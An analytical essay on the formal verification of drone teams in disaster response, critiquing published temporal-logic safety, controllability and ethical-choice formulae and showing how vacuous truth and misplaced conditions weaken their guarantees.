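*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* defines safety as nothing bad happening. Seven of Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's safety formulae cover launching, landing, weather, routes and intruders, and each has a trigger and a response.

| Trigger | Required response | When |
|---|---|---|
| The silver commander orders a launch | Both drones launch | Eventually |
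| The silver commander orders a landing | Both drones land | Eventually |
| Before flight, the wind is too strong, the rain heavy or the visibility low | The drones are on the ground | Next state |
| The two drones' planned routes conflict | The environment agent reports it | Next state |
| A planned route crosses a no-fly zone | The environment agent reports it | Next state |
| A drone enters a no-fly zone | The environment agent reports it | Next state |
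| A drone detects an intruder or is above its safe altitude | The drone starts its emergency avoidance | Next state |

The responses in the next state make the last five safety properties in the technical sense, but none of them forbids the bad event itself. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn give "do not enter a no-fly zone" as an example of a safety rule. As a formula that would be

AG not (drone in no-fly zone)

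The printed formula instead requires a report after the drone has entered. A team whose drones flew into the zone every day would satisfy it if a report followed each time. This weaker rule is defensible, because no design can stop a gust from blowing a drone over a boundary, but a team can reliably report the entry. Still, the two rules give a certifier different guarantees, even though both are called "safety".

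The weather formula is narrow in another way because it applies only before take-off. It does not cover a storm that arrives when the drones are already over the disaster area. The intruder formula has a tighter deadline than the one for the Executive, since avoidance must start at the next step, but it sets no minimum distance, and one would be hard to express in the drone model.

### How far "eventually" reaches

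The launch formula, with shorter names, reads as follows in print:

AG (launch ordered → AF (drone 1 launches) and (drone 2 launches))

According to the accompanying text, both drones must launch at some time after the order. But in the formula, the brackets after AF ("eventually") close before "and", so AF covers only the first drone. The usual conventions support this reading. In the documentation for LTSmin, another model checker, "eventually" binds more tightly than "and", which binds more tightly than the arrow. An example in the MCMAS manual from Imperial College London also treats whatever follows "and" as part of the conclusion. Read this way, the formula requires the second drone to be launching in the same state in which the commander gives the order.

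Suppose the commander gives the order at step 3, drone 1 launches at step 5, and drone 2 launches at step 6. Each drone stays in its launch state for only one step.

| After the arrow | Meaning | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| AF (drone 1 launches) and (drone 2 launches) | Drone 1 launches at some time, and drone 2 is launching already | False |
| AF (drone 1 launches) and AF (drone 2 launches) | Each drone launches at some time | True |
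| AF (drone 1 launches and drone 2 launches) | Both drones are launching at the same moment, at some time | False |

Only the formula on the middle line matches the English. The landing formula has the same brackets, and as printed it requires the second drone to be landing at the moment of the order. This may be only a misprint. A formula in the 2011 report on unmanned aircraft has a similar error, a stray "not" that allows an agent to believe it is taxiing only if it does not believe it has clearance. The version for another checker, a few pages earlier, states the rule correctly. Such errors are easy to make and to miss, and a checker will test a formula whether or not it expresses the intended rule.

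Even the corrected launch formula holds largely because of the model's fairness conditions, which require both drones in the first team to move towards a task infinitely often. If a drone on the ground can reach a task only by launching, it eventually launches on every run the checker considers, whatever the commander does. The conditions also exclude any run in which one of these drones crashes and never flies again, which is a strange omission from a safety check unless the model lets a crashed drone return to service.

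If MCMAS found the launch formula true exactly as printed, then probably either the second drone is always launching when the order comes, or the order never comes.

### True because nothing happened

In logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. A rule with a trigger is therefore vacuously true in any model where the trigger never occurs. If a modeller forgot to let the weather in the environment agent change from calm to rough, the checker would report the weather formula as true, and the result would look just like a real proof. The air traffic system that grounds every aircraft passes its safety check for much the same reason.

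*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) models part of ICAROUS, a NASA prototype that lets developers assemble a drone's abilities from separate modules. One module was supposed to start the flight plan once the mission phase became "flight". The first model never finished its simulated mission. After take-off it looped without starting anything, because no part of the program ever set the phase to "flight". Any rule beginning "whenever the phase is flight" would therefore have been true of that model, regardless of what it required.

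They found the fault through the simulation's output, a search for endless loops and an inspection of the model. They then checked a one-line formula, "eventually the phase is flight", and got the same endless run as a counterexample. The simplest remedy for vacuous truth is to run a separate check like this for each rule with a trigger, to confirm that the trigger can occur. In the logic of the drone study the formula is EF (trigger), and MCMAS can print a run that reaches the trigger. Checkers like Spin test whether a formula is true of every run, so there the engineer can check the claim that the trigger never occurs, and a counterexample would show that it can.

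Even if a rule's trigger is reachable, the rule may still fail to catch a mistake. An engineer can test this directly by planting an error, as the 2011 report did with the turn to the right. If the formula stays true after the engineer has broken the behaviour it is meant to protect, the formula or the model is faulty.

If assumptions contradict each other, no run can satisfy them all, so no run can break a rule and every rule comes out true. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) guards against this in a design for an aircraft collision avoidance system. DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. The developers entered their 32 detailed requirements into the tool Alloy and first had it generate examples that satisfied all of them together. They then checked that the detailed requirements implied the general ones.

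A fleet that never flies can satisfy a prohibition, so the specification also needs a requirement to act. Humphrey and Muñoz combined the two in a single formula after finding that their repaired model kept setting the same flight plan. The formula required the number of times the plan was set to eventually reach one and never exceed it, which ruled out programs that never set the plan as well as those that set it more than once.

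Abeywickrama and Ramchurn checked their model for deadlocks, states in which no agent can make progress, and stepped through some situations by hand. These checks help, but they don't show that every rule's trigger can occur. The printed formulae include no check that the weather can turn risky or that a drone can enter a no-fly zone. A certifier could reasonably ask for one such check beside each rule. The model takes under ten seconds to verify, so the extra checks should take little time.

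### Deadlines and rules that override each other

A missing deadline was a limitation that Webster and colleagues saw in their own work. They suggested checkers that can express "within 5 seconds", and noted that a rule such as leaving the landing area "as soon as it is possible" would still be awkward. Recent work on air traffic control has put deadlines into the formulae. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures*, wrote the duties of pilots and controllers in temporal logic, using the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their typical response rule is

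G (trigger → F≤δ response)

where δ is a number of seconds. In one of their examples, a controller tells a flight to descend, the crew repeats the instruction eight seconds later, and radar shows the aircraft descending after 20 seconds. With a limit of ten seconds for the crew's reply, this flight would pass. With a limit of five it would fail, and the monitor would know by the sixth second.

Some of their rules should hold even when nothing happens. For example, no aircraft may take off from a runway before it has authorisation for that runway, and an aircraft that stays parked obeys this rule. Luvini and colleagues express it with an operator called "weak until", which rules out take-off before authorisation but doesn't require authorisation ever to arrive. An ordinary "until" would require it, so an aircraft that stayed at the gate without authorisation would count as a violation.

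This is runtime monitoring, which checks a system against formulae while it operates. The program turns radio speech into events, combines them with radar and onboard data, and tests only the run in progress. It can't prove anything about flights that have not happened, but it needs no model of how pilots behave. On real traffic, it scored 0.85 against violations marked by people, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In 1,495 synthetic situations, the formulae gave the expected result every time. This suggests much of the remaining error comes from interpreting the radio and other data, though the synthetic cases may also have been easier.

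The formulae are useful only if the monitor evaluates them correctly, so *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) verifies a monitor's implementation. One of its cases is a program that uses positions and velocities to calculate whether a drone is still "well clear" of another aircraft, which defines the bad event numerically.

Luvini and colleagues also reconstructed two accidents from the official reports. In 2006, the controller at Lexington cleared Comair flight 5191 to taxi to runway 22, but the crew took off from runway 26, which was unlit and too short. Of the 50 people on board, 49 died. A formula that required only that the crew have clearance, without naming the runway, could have missed the error.

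Two aircraft collided at Überlingen in 2002, killing all 71 people on board. In the last minute, a controller told one crew to descend while their onboard collision avoidance system was signalling them to climb, and they descended. Their descent would have satisfied a formula that required aircraft to follow the controller, but under international rules an active onboard warning takes precedence. The monitor's formulae include this order of precedence, and in both reconstructions the monitor detected the deviation before the impact.

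## Controllability: who may take over, and when

If a rule gives an onboard warning priority over an air traffic controller, the crew knows in advance which to follow. A disaster-response team needs many such rules. For example, a commander may ask to fly a drone by hand just as it is avoiding a helicopter, or want to send it elsewhere while a colleague is using it to lower medical supplies.

These rules should secure a property that Abeywickrama and Ramchurn call controllability, which they define as "meaningful control between humans and agents so authority can be shared and assigned". The purpose is to reach collective and responsible decisions. The definition doesn't include a test for whether a team meets this aim, so the formulae have to provide one. Other fields use similar words for different properties, and a certifier could easily mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

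### Steering, reasons and strategies

Control engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For example, suppose a pilot flies a drone along a straight line and chooses a thrust at each step. Each step adds the drone's current speed to its position and the thrust to its speed. The pilot can get the drone from rest at position 0 to position p with speed s in two steps, by applying a thrust of p and then a thrust of s − p. If the motor jams, no sequence works. The calculation is the same whoever applies the thrust, so a hijacked drone is as controllable as one flown by its owner.

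Ethicists are more interested in whose reasons the machine responds to. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Under that theory, people have the control over an action that responsibility requires only if the process behind it is their own and would respond to strong reasons for acting differently. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help but cannot go out does not meet the second condition.

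Applied to machines, this gives two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires its actions to be traceable to a proper moral understanding held by at least one person who designed it or works with it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts tracking with classical control theory, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and a machine.

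Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator's. A drone may therefore be under meaningful human control even when it refuses a commander's request, if it refuses for a reason that its designers rightly built in, and obeying every order does not guarantee such control. Tracking concerns what the system would do in different circumstances, so model checking can help with part of the assessment by covering runs that no test flight produces. It can show that the drone responds to a reason on the engineer's list, such as an intruder. Whether the list is complete is a moral question, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

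Strategic ability is a more technical notion. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula

⟨⟨commander⟩⟩ F manual

means that the commander has a strategy, a choice of action for each situation, that sooner or later leads to manual control no matter how everyone else acts. EF manual is much weaker, because the run that leads to manual control may depend on helpful choices by the drone, the other commanders and the weather.

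Suppose a drone listens on one of two radio channels, and a commander can try only once to request control. The commander gets control if the channels match; otherwise, the drone keeps flying autonomously.

| How the drone's channel is set | EF manual | ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩ F manual |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, and the commander's screen shows it | True | True |
| In advance, but the commander can't see it | True | False |
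| By the drone, at the moment of the attempt | True | False |

When the channel is hidden, there is always a request that would work, but the commander can't tell which. A strategy the commander could follow has to use the same channel in both cases. Some versions of ATL let a strategy depend on facts the agent cannot see, so they would wrongly classify the commander as able to take control. When the drone picks its channel at the last moment, the commander alone has no strategy, but the commander and drone together have one, because they can agree on a channel beforehand.

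Someone may also be able to take over a drone without being authorised to, for example by using a stolen radio. The team would want a proof that no outsider has a strategy for doing this. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023) applied this kind of checking to Social Explainable AI, a decentralised approach to AI built around human users. Researchers in that area had until then focused on making the intended functions work.

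### When the drone may refuse

The drone study has five dilemmas about control, numbered D4.1 to D4.5. In D4.1, a bronze commander asks to fly a drone by hand. The drone should refuse if it has detected an intruder, is above its safe altitude or is low on battery. With shorter names, formulae 11 and 12 are

AG (request → AX allowed)

AG (allowed → AX manual)

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn write that these two formulas ensure that the commander gets manual control only if the drone is neither avoiding an emergency nor low on battery, but neither formula contains a term for either condition. Comparing three drones that respond differently to requests shows how much this matters. In the comparison, "emergency" covers both grounds for refusal.

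| Requirement | Drone that always agrees | Drone that refuses only in an emergency | Drone that never agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG (request → AX allowed) | True | False | False |
| AG ((request and emergency) → AX not allowed) | False | True | True |
| AG ((request and not emergency) → AX allowed) | True | True | False |

The middle drone is the desired one, but it violates formula 11 the first time it refuses a request, while the drone that always agrees satisfies the formula. Only the two longer formulae together identify the desired drone.

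An ISPL program defines each name in a formula as a condition on the agents' states, so a definition could change this verdict. If "request" covers only requests made outside an emergency, formula 11 usefully guarantees that those requests succeed, but a drone that also agreed during emergencies would satisfy it. If "allowed" excludes emergencies by definition, permission during an emergency is impossible whatever the drone does. Under each of these readings, formula 11 does not test whether the drone refuses when it should.

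The model does contain this rule, in the commander's evolution function. But formulas are meant to catch mistakes in such rules, and formula 11 would not catch the most obvious mistake, leaving the rule out.

Even the two longer formulae do not cover an emergency that begins after the drone has agreed, as in the six-state example. If the engineers want the drone to take control back at that point, they also need the formula AG not (manual and emergency).

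Rules for crewed spacecraft are similar. In NASA-STD-8719.29, NASA requires that the crew be able to override automation when switching to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event. NASA also requires that the crew be able to control the flight path manually, except during the part of the ascent through the atmosphere where structural and thermal margins cancel out the benefits.

Both of these rules begin with something the crew must be able to do and then limit the exceptions. "Only outside an emergency" gives the commander no such ability, and a drone that never hands over control complies with it perfectly. ATL can express what is missing:

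AG (not emergency → ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩ F (manual or emergency))

This means that whenever there is no emergency, the commander has a strategy that leads either to manual control or to a new emergency, whatever the drone does. A drone could still keep control forever by declaring one emergency after another, so a certifier would also want to know what counts as an emergency and who decides. In D4.1, that decision depends largely on the drone's own sensors, whereas engineers can work out the exception in the ascent rule before launch.

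### Eight steps after a lost link

D4.2 and D4.3 are about changing a drone's route. In D4.2 a silver commander wants to replan, and the drone may refuse on the same grounds as before. In D4.3 the silver commander asks the planning agent for a new route, and the agent refuses if the drone's bronze commander is busy, for instance flying the drone by hand.

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (2015) reports lab tests in which 40 participants supervised drones that could drop out of the mission. Workloads were lower and replanning went better when people and software allocated the tasks together than when people allocated them alone.

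Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave conflicts between two people for future work, but D4.3 looks like such a conflict. The silver commander wants to send the drone somewhere while the bronze commander is using it, and the software decides in favour of the bronze commander, who has the lower rank. This is probably sensible, since the bronze commander has the controls and the live video, but an emergency service might want to make this decision about the chain of command itself.

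Formulae 1 to 8 apply these rules after drone 1 loses contact. All eight have the form AG (trigger → AX response).

| Steps after the loss of contact | What must be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | The silver commander orders the other drones to stop |
| 2 | Drone 2 is on standby, and the silver commander asks to replan |
| 3 | The request is allowed |
| 4 | The silver commander replans |
| 5 | The planning agent checks whether drone 2's bronze commander is busy |
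| 6 | The planning agent may plan a route |
| 7 | The planning agent plans the route |
| 8 | Drone 2 moves towards its task |

The response in each formula is the trigger of the next, so the eight combine into a single formula, however the program defines the names:

AG (drone 1 loses contact → AX AX AX AX AX AX AX AX drone 2 moves towards its task)

If all eight are true, every loss of contact leads to drone 2 setting off eight steps later. In this sequence, the drone never refuses a new route, and the planning agent never finds the bronze commander busy. Step 5 always brings in the planning agent, so the silver commander never draws the route by hand, although the study allows it.

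Drone 2 has been on standby since step 2, and perhaps a drone on standby in the model can't meet an intruder or be under manual control. In that case nothing would ever justify a refusal and the formulae could all be true, but they would not be evidence that the refusals work. Formula 3 covers every replanning request, including those unconnected with a lost link. If a silver commander can ask to replan while drone 2 is avoiding an aircraft, the formula requires the request to succeed.

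The stop order in formula 2 has no exceptions either. Drone 2 must be on standby at the next step even if its bronze commander is lowering a box. So a silver commander can stop a colleague's drone without a check but needs one to redirect it. Stopping is often safer, but not when an aircraft is approaching. Formula 24, the safety rule on intruders, requires drone 1 to begin emergency avoidance at the next step. If drone 2 has the same rule and a stop order arrives at the same time as an intruder, drone 2 must be both on standby and avoiding the intruder at the next step. Assuming those are separate states, it can't do both, and the engineers have to decide which requirement takes priority.

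### Permission to crash

In D4.4, a drone has suddenly failed and can reach only two crash sites, a hangar that holds the team's aircraft and critical equipment, and a full public car park. The drone's evaluation may favour the hangar, but the silver commander may have reasons to protect it that the drone doesn't know about. The study therefore requires the drone to ask the silver commander before crashing into the hangar.

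Under formulae 13 to 16, a drone considering the hangar must ask for authorisation at the next step, and the commander must authorise or reject at the step after that. The drone then crashes into the hangar if the commander authorises, or into the car park if the commander rejects.

The stated purpose is that authorisation comes first. But formula 15 requires a crash to follow authorisation, which is the converse of requiring authorisation before a crash. A drone that flew straight into the hangar without considering or asking anything would satisfy all four formulae, because none of their triggers would occur. The missing requirement is

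not E (not authorised U in hangar)

where U means "until". No run may exist in which the commander has given no authorisation up to the moment the drone hits the hangar. The rule that no aircraft takes off before it has authorisation for its runway has the same shape.

The formulae also omit the case where the commander does not answer. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn write that the drone must use the car park if authorisation does not arrive, but in formula 14 the commander always answers at the next step. If the drone is failing, an answer could easily come too late. A more realistic model would allow the commander not to answer, and would then require the drone to choose the car park.

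For this dilemma, MCMAS returned a counterexample to the formula requiring the silver commander to authorise the crash. In that run, the commander refused. The run is acceptable because the commander was using authority that the rule provides. Changing the model to make the formula true would have removed the commander's right to refuse.

Another oddity is that crashing into the team's own property requires permission, while crashing into the public's cars does not. A regulator acting for the public might prefer the reverse.

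D4.5 concerns the exchange of routes and availability between drones from the two different teams. A drone might conceal its status to benefit its own users. The study's rule is that it must reveal its status if the drone that asks is in flight, and may conceal it if that drone is on the ground. Formula 17 is

AG (drone 1 asks for status → AX drone 3 provides status)

The condition about flight is missing again, and it belongs on the left of the arrow. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also call this a dilemma about lying, but the formula does not rule out lying, since a drone that always replied "available" would satisfy it. A rule against lying has to connect the reply with the facts, for example by requiring that drone 3 report itself available only if it is.

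### What the commander knows

Two more formulae use the knowledge operator K. According to the text, formula 25 means that when a drone is in emergency avoidance, its bronze commander knows that manual control is unavailable. Formula 26 is meant to make this common knowledge in the whole collective. The printed version of formula 25 is

AG (request → K(commander, allowed))

Going by the names, this means that whenever the commander asks for control, the commander knows it is allowed, which is close to the opposite of the text. The program could in principle define "allowed" to mean "unavailable", but then formula 12 would make no sense, because in it "allowed" leads to manual control at the next step.

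The printed version also fits badly with formula 11. An agent can know only what is true, because its actual state is always among those it considers possible. Formula 25 therefore requires permission to exist already at the moment of the request, whereas under formula 11 it comes a step later. If "request" and "allowed" are separate states of the commander, they are never true together, and formula 25 can hold only in a model where the commander never makes a request.

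A formula closer to the text is

AG (avoiding → K(commander, avoiding))

since a commander who knows that the drone is avoiding something can conclude that it will refuse. This requirement is demanding. It is false in the six-state team, where a commander who is watching is in the same local state whether the drone is cruising or avoiding. Adding a warning light, as a variable in the commander's local state that follows the drone's actions, would make it true. If the drone's reports arrived a step late, it would be false again at the start of each avoidance.

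The text may instead mean that the commander knows the rule against manual control during avoidance. If the rule is true in every reachable state, then every agent in the model counts as knowing it, even a commander who has never read the manual, and it is also common knowledge. Proving that the commander knows the rule would therefore add nothing to a proof of the rule itself.

An emergency in progress can be common knowledge in formula 26's group only if the warning reaches both teams, including people and drones who have nothing to do with the one in trouble. This is possible in a model where all actions are instantly visible, but generally not over a radio link that can lose messages, as the one-bit example showed.

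### The commander as a program

The model includes the warning light in the commander's local state, which equates what is on the screen with what the commander knows. This is a simplification, because real commanders sometimes look away or misread what they see.

The modelled commanders are in one respect harder to deal with than real ones, because the checker also tries choices that a sensible person would rarely make, such as asking for control repeatedly. But they never tire, and they press the wrong button only if the modeller has listed that as an action. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn name slow reactions, fatigue and loss of focus among the causes of control problems. They suggest that the mission software should assess commanders' fitness before giving them a drone, perhaps through head-mounted displays that monitor attention and overload. However, none of the printed formulae includes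 fatigue or attention, and the planning agent checks only whether a commander is busy.

Some of the formulae are requirements on people. If MCMAS finds formula 1 true, for example, this confirms that the modeller wrote a silver commander who always gives the stop order. It is not evidence that a person at a base station would give it. A certifier could reasonably move such formulae to the list of assumptions, which already includes the assumption that pilots act to keep their aircraft safe. The certifier could then ask how the emergency service trains and supervises its commanders to meet these requirements.

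The authorisation in D4.4 depends heavily on an assumption of this kind. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) explains why having an operator in the chain is too loose a requirement for autonomous weapons. Operators have little time and partial information, the way a system presents its options can bias them, and they tend to accept its proposals passively. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a person may be unable to supervise a system that works at a speed and scale far beyond human capability. A silver commander who has seconds to choose between a hangar and a car park may well approve whatever the drone suggests.

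An engineer can test for this by deleting "reject" from the silver commander's protocol and rerunning the check. Formulae 13 to 15 would still be true if they were true before, and formula 16 would be true because its trigger would never occur. The formulae therefore cannot distinguish a commander who exercises judgement from one who approves everything. If a safety requirement fails after the deletion, the certifier learns that it depended on the commander's option to reject.

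Richer models of people existed well before the drone study. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) outlined a way to check teams of astronauts and robots using Brahms, a language for simulating people at work. Activities in Brahms take time and have priorities, and a person begins one only if their beliefs meet its conditions. Brahms also lists facts and beliefs separately, so a model can include a scientist who still believes a rover is in a crater after it has left.

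One of their examples is a handover in both directions. A robot on Mars has orders to photograph two locations, and an astronaut interrupts to ask for a picture of a third. The robot should stop what it is doing as soon as the astronaut asks, photograph exactly the right place, resume the original tasks when told to, and eventually deliver all three pictures. The formulae printed in the drone study cover how manual control begins, but not how it ends or what happens to the drone's earlier task.

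Keeping facts and beliefs apart also makes it possible to check for mode confusion, in which a person acts on a wrong belief about what the automation is doing. Suppose a drone takes control back whenever it swerves, and tells the commander so on the screen. The modeller gives the commander a variable for who the commander thinks is flying, and checks

AG (commander believes manual → manual)

If the commander reads every message immediately, the formula is true. But if the modeller adds the action "miss the message", the checker finds a run in which the commander takes control, the drone swerves and takes back control, and the commander, still watching the video, tries to lower the medical supplies.

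No display can keep a commander correctly informed if the model lets the commander miss messages forever, so the modeller has to set a limit, such as three steps. The requirement is then that a wrong belief lasts no longer than three steps and that nothing the commander does in the meantime can cause harm. Model checking can establish whether a design meets this requirement, but the limit has to come from observing people using the screen, preferably when they are tired.

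## Ethical formulae: what is proved when a choice is called permissible

A drone that has lost its radio link can't ask a commander where to crash, so it has to follow whatever rule its engineers built in. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* covers several emergencies of this kind and checks formulae about which choices are permissible, meaning that the ethical principle in force allows them. A certifier could easily mistake a proof that a choice is permissible for a proof that it is morally right.

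### A dilemma as a list of numbers

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn give a formal definition of a dilemma, their word for a situation with no clearly best option. It has four parts, written (A, C, u, W):

- A is the set of actions open to the drone;
- C is the set of consequences, and each action a has exactly one, c(a);
- u gives each consequence a whole number, its utility, which is negative if the consequence involves harm and zero or more if it doesn't;
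- W is the set of options, the actions that the ethical principle permits.

The study uses two principles. The utilitarian principle permits an action a if u(c(a)) ≥ u(c(b)) for every available action b, so it permits only the actions with the highest utility. The do-no-harm principle permits a if u(c(a)) ≥ 0.

Suppose a drone that has lost contact can come down in three places, with these illustrative utilities:

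| Where the drone comes down | Utility | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field, damaging only itself | −1 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Parked cars | −3 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A group of people | −10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The utilitarian principle always permits at least one option, because any finite list of scores has a highest one. Do-no-harm permits none of the options here, so the drone has no instruction. A robot that can stand still can follow such a rule, but this drone will come down somewhere whatever the rule.

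An engineer could fix this by giving the field a utility of zero, reasoning that a broken drone is a financial rather than a moral loss. The study lists utilities separately for each principle, so the engineer could make this change for do-no-harm alone. But the engineer would then be deciding what counts as harm by looking at what the principle would otherwise forbid.

Assigning the numbers also ends the dilemma in the ordinary sense. With the field at −1 and the cars at −3, the field is the preferred option, and the utilitarian drone would have a choice only if options tied for the highest value. The engineer makes the difficult moral judgements when filling in the second column of the table, before the model checker runs.

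### What formulae 9 and 10 test

If we swap the utilities of the field and the people, so that the field has −10 and the people have −1, the utilitarian principle permits the drone to crash into the people and forbids it to crash into the field.

Formula 9 concerns the loss of contact. With shorter names, it is

AG (allowed consequences, set 1 → AX allowed actions, set 1)

In the model, the drone compares the utilities in one state and reports the permitted actions in the next. Going by the names, the formula requires that whenever the comparison yields a particular set of consequences, the matching set of actions follows. Formula 10 is the same requirement for a drone about to crash into a football stadium, and the study has similar formulae for the other possible sets. For the three landing places, they would look like this:

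AG (field ranked best → AX field permitted)

AG (cars ranked best → AX cars permitted)

AG (people ranked best → AX people permitted)

With the original numbers, only the trigger of the top formula occurs, and after the swap, only the trigger of the bottom one does. All three formulae are true in both cases, two of them vacuously each time, so MCMAS would report the same results for a drone that avoids people and a drone that aims at them. Verifying formulae of this kind can prove that the drone applies its ranking, but it doesn't constrain what that ranking is.

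A formula that exposes the swap has to mention the people directly:

AG (field available → not people permitted)

This is true with the original numbers and false after the swap. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish properties that test whether a program correctly implements its ethical theory from properties that test, in particular scenarios, whether it has the right ethical rules. They compare this distinction to the one between verification and validation. Formulae 9 and 10 test the implementation, and the formula about the people tests the rules in a particular scenario. To write that last formula, someone has to judge the case without consulting the utilities.

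The verdict also does not determine where the drone crashes. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn note that the states in which the drone evaluates consequences and reports actions do not alter any agent's behaviour, but are there to show the engineer how the drone reached its verdict. A certifier would therefore also need a formula requiring the drone to come down only where the verdict permits.

### The stadium and the aircraft

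In the study's hardest case, a drone above a football stadium during a match has a few seconds of battery left. It can crash into the stadium and hit spectators or players, or climb above 500 feet and collide with a small civilian aircraft carrying passengers. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn compare this to the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five workers on one track and one on another, but they note an important difference in that the aircraft might survive the collision.

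Their definition gives each action exactly one consequence, so it cannot express that a collision might bring the aircraft down. The engineer has to decide in advance whether it does. Suppose the stadium crash has a utility of −10, a collision that the aircraft survives has −1, and one that brings it down has −50. The utilitarian drone must then hit the aircraft if the engineer lists the collision as survivable, and the stadium if the engineer lists it as fatal.

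With a probability p that the aircraft goes down, the expected utility of the collision is

−50p − 1(1 − p) = −1 − 49p

This equals −10 when p = 9/49, or about 18 per cent. Below that, the collision has the higher expected utility, and above it the stadium crash does. The right choice under this theory therefore depends on an estimate of p, which the model does not include. It also depends on the size of the utilities. Changing −50 to −1,000 would lower the threshold from 18 per cent to just under 1 per cent. In the table of landing places, an engineer could change −10 to −1,000 without affecting any verdict, because the utilitarian principle uses only the order of the numbers and do-no-harm uses only their sign.

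Some logics include probabilities. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) proposes one based on expected utility, with an algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from how desirable and how likely the outcomes are, for several agents with incomplete information. One of its applications is the Miners' Puzzle. In the usual version, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average, so the rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save one more. A model with one certain consequence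 per action cannot represent that reasoning.

The list of options is an assumption, just as the numbers are. A drone with enough power to climb to an aircraft may also have enough to reach the edge of the pitch, but the checker evaluates only the actions that the engineer listed.

### Policies that rank wrongs

An older design ranks the wrongs a plan might involve instead of using utilities. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) builds this design into Ethan, a language for belief-desire-intention agents like the Executive that flew a simulated aircraft through UK airspace. An Ethan agent normally uses its regular plans, which its designers assume to be ethical. If no plan applies, or the ones it has tried aren't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ranked ethical concerns it might violate.

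The agent compares the gravest violations first and considers lesser ones only to break a tie. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land, and the planner offers three places. The last column, the sum of the ranks, is not part of the design.

| Landing place | Concerns at risk, with rank (5 is gravest) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low flying (2), own aircraft (1) | 10 |
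| Field with people | People (5), low flying (2) | 7 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low flying (2) | 6 |

The agent chooses the road. The road's worst violation is as grave as the power-line field's, but the field also has a violation of rank 3. Adding up the ranks would also select the road. If the road were closed, the agent would land among the power lines, whereas adding up the ranks would have it land among the people. Under a ranked policy, no number of lesser wrongs can outweigh a graver one, although enough small harms can do so when the policy uses utilities instead.

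To verify the agent, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming, so the agent needs a new plan. They had Agent JPF explore every order in which the plans might be tried and might succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern, and each took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. In words, each property is

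always (the chosen plan violates concern k → every untried plan violates k or a concern at least as grave)

The agent does something unethical only when no remaining plan is more ethical. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the fuller version of the work, adds the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The property therefore still holds if the planner fails to detect people in a field and the agent lands on them.

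These properties are better protected against a swap than formulae 9 and 10. Both the properties and the program specify the order of the concerns, so a mistake in one can cause a check to fail.

The 2013 paper contains such a slip. In another of its scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The text gives damage to the agent's own aircraft the lowest rank, 1, and a collision with a manned aircraft the highest, 4. The printed program swaps these ranks. Under the paper's own rule for comparing plans, an agent running that program would continue straight into the manned aircraft. The paper reports that the agent turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the listing. Checking the program against properties written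 from the order in the text would reveal the mistake, but checking would not help if an engineer sincerely believed in the wrong order and used it in both the program and the properties.

The policy also does not account for how badly a plan violates a concern. Choosing a field with one person at its edge violates "do not collide with people", and so does choosing a field where a school is holding a sports day. Even a plan with a one in a thousand chance of hitting anyone counts as a violation if the planner labels it as one.

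### Consequence engines

A planner that labels plans needs a source for those labels. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a component called a consequence engine, which simulates each of a robot's possible actions and scores the predicted outcome for each person and robot nearby. In their starting design, an outcome scores 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total score for the humans, and from those it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

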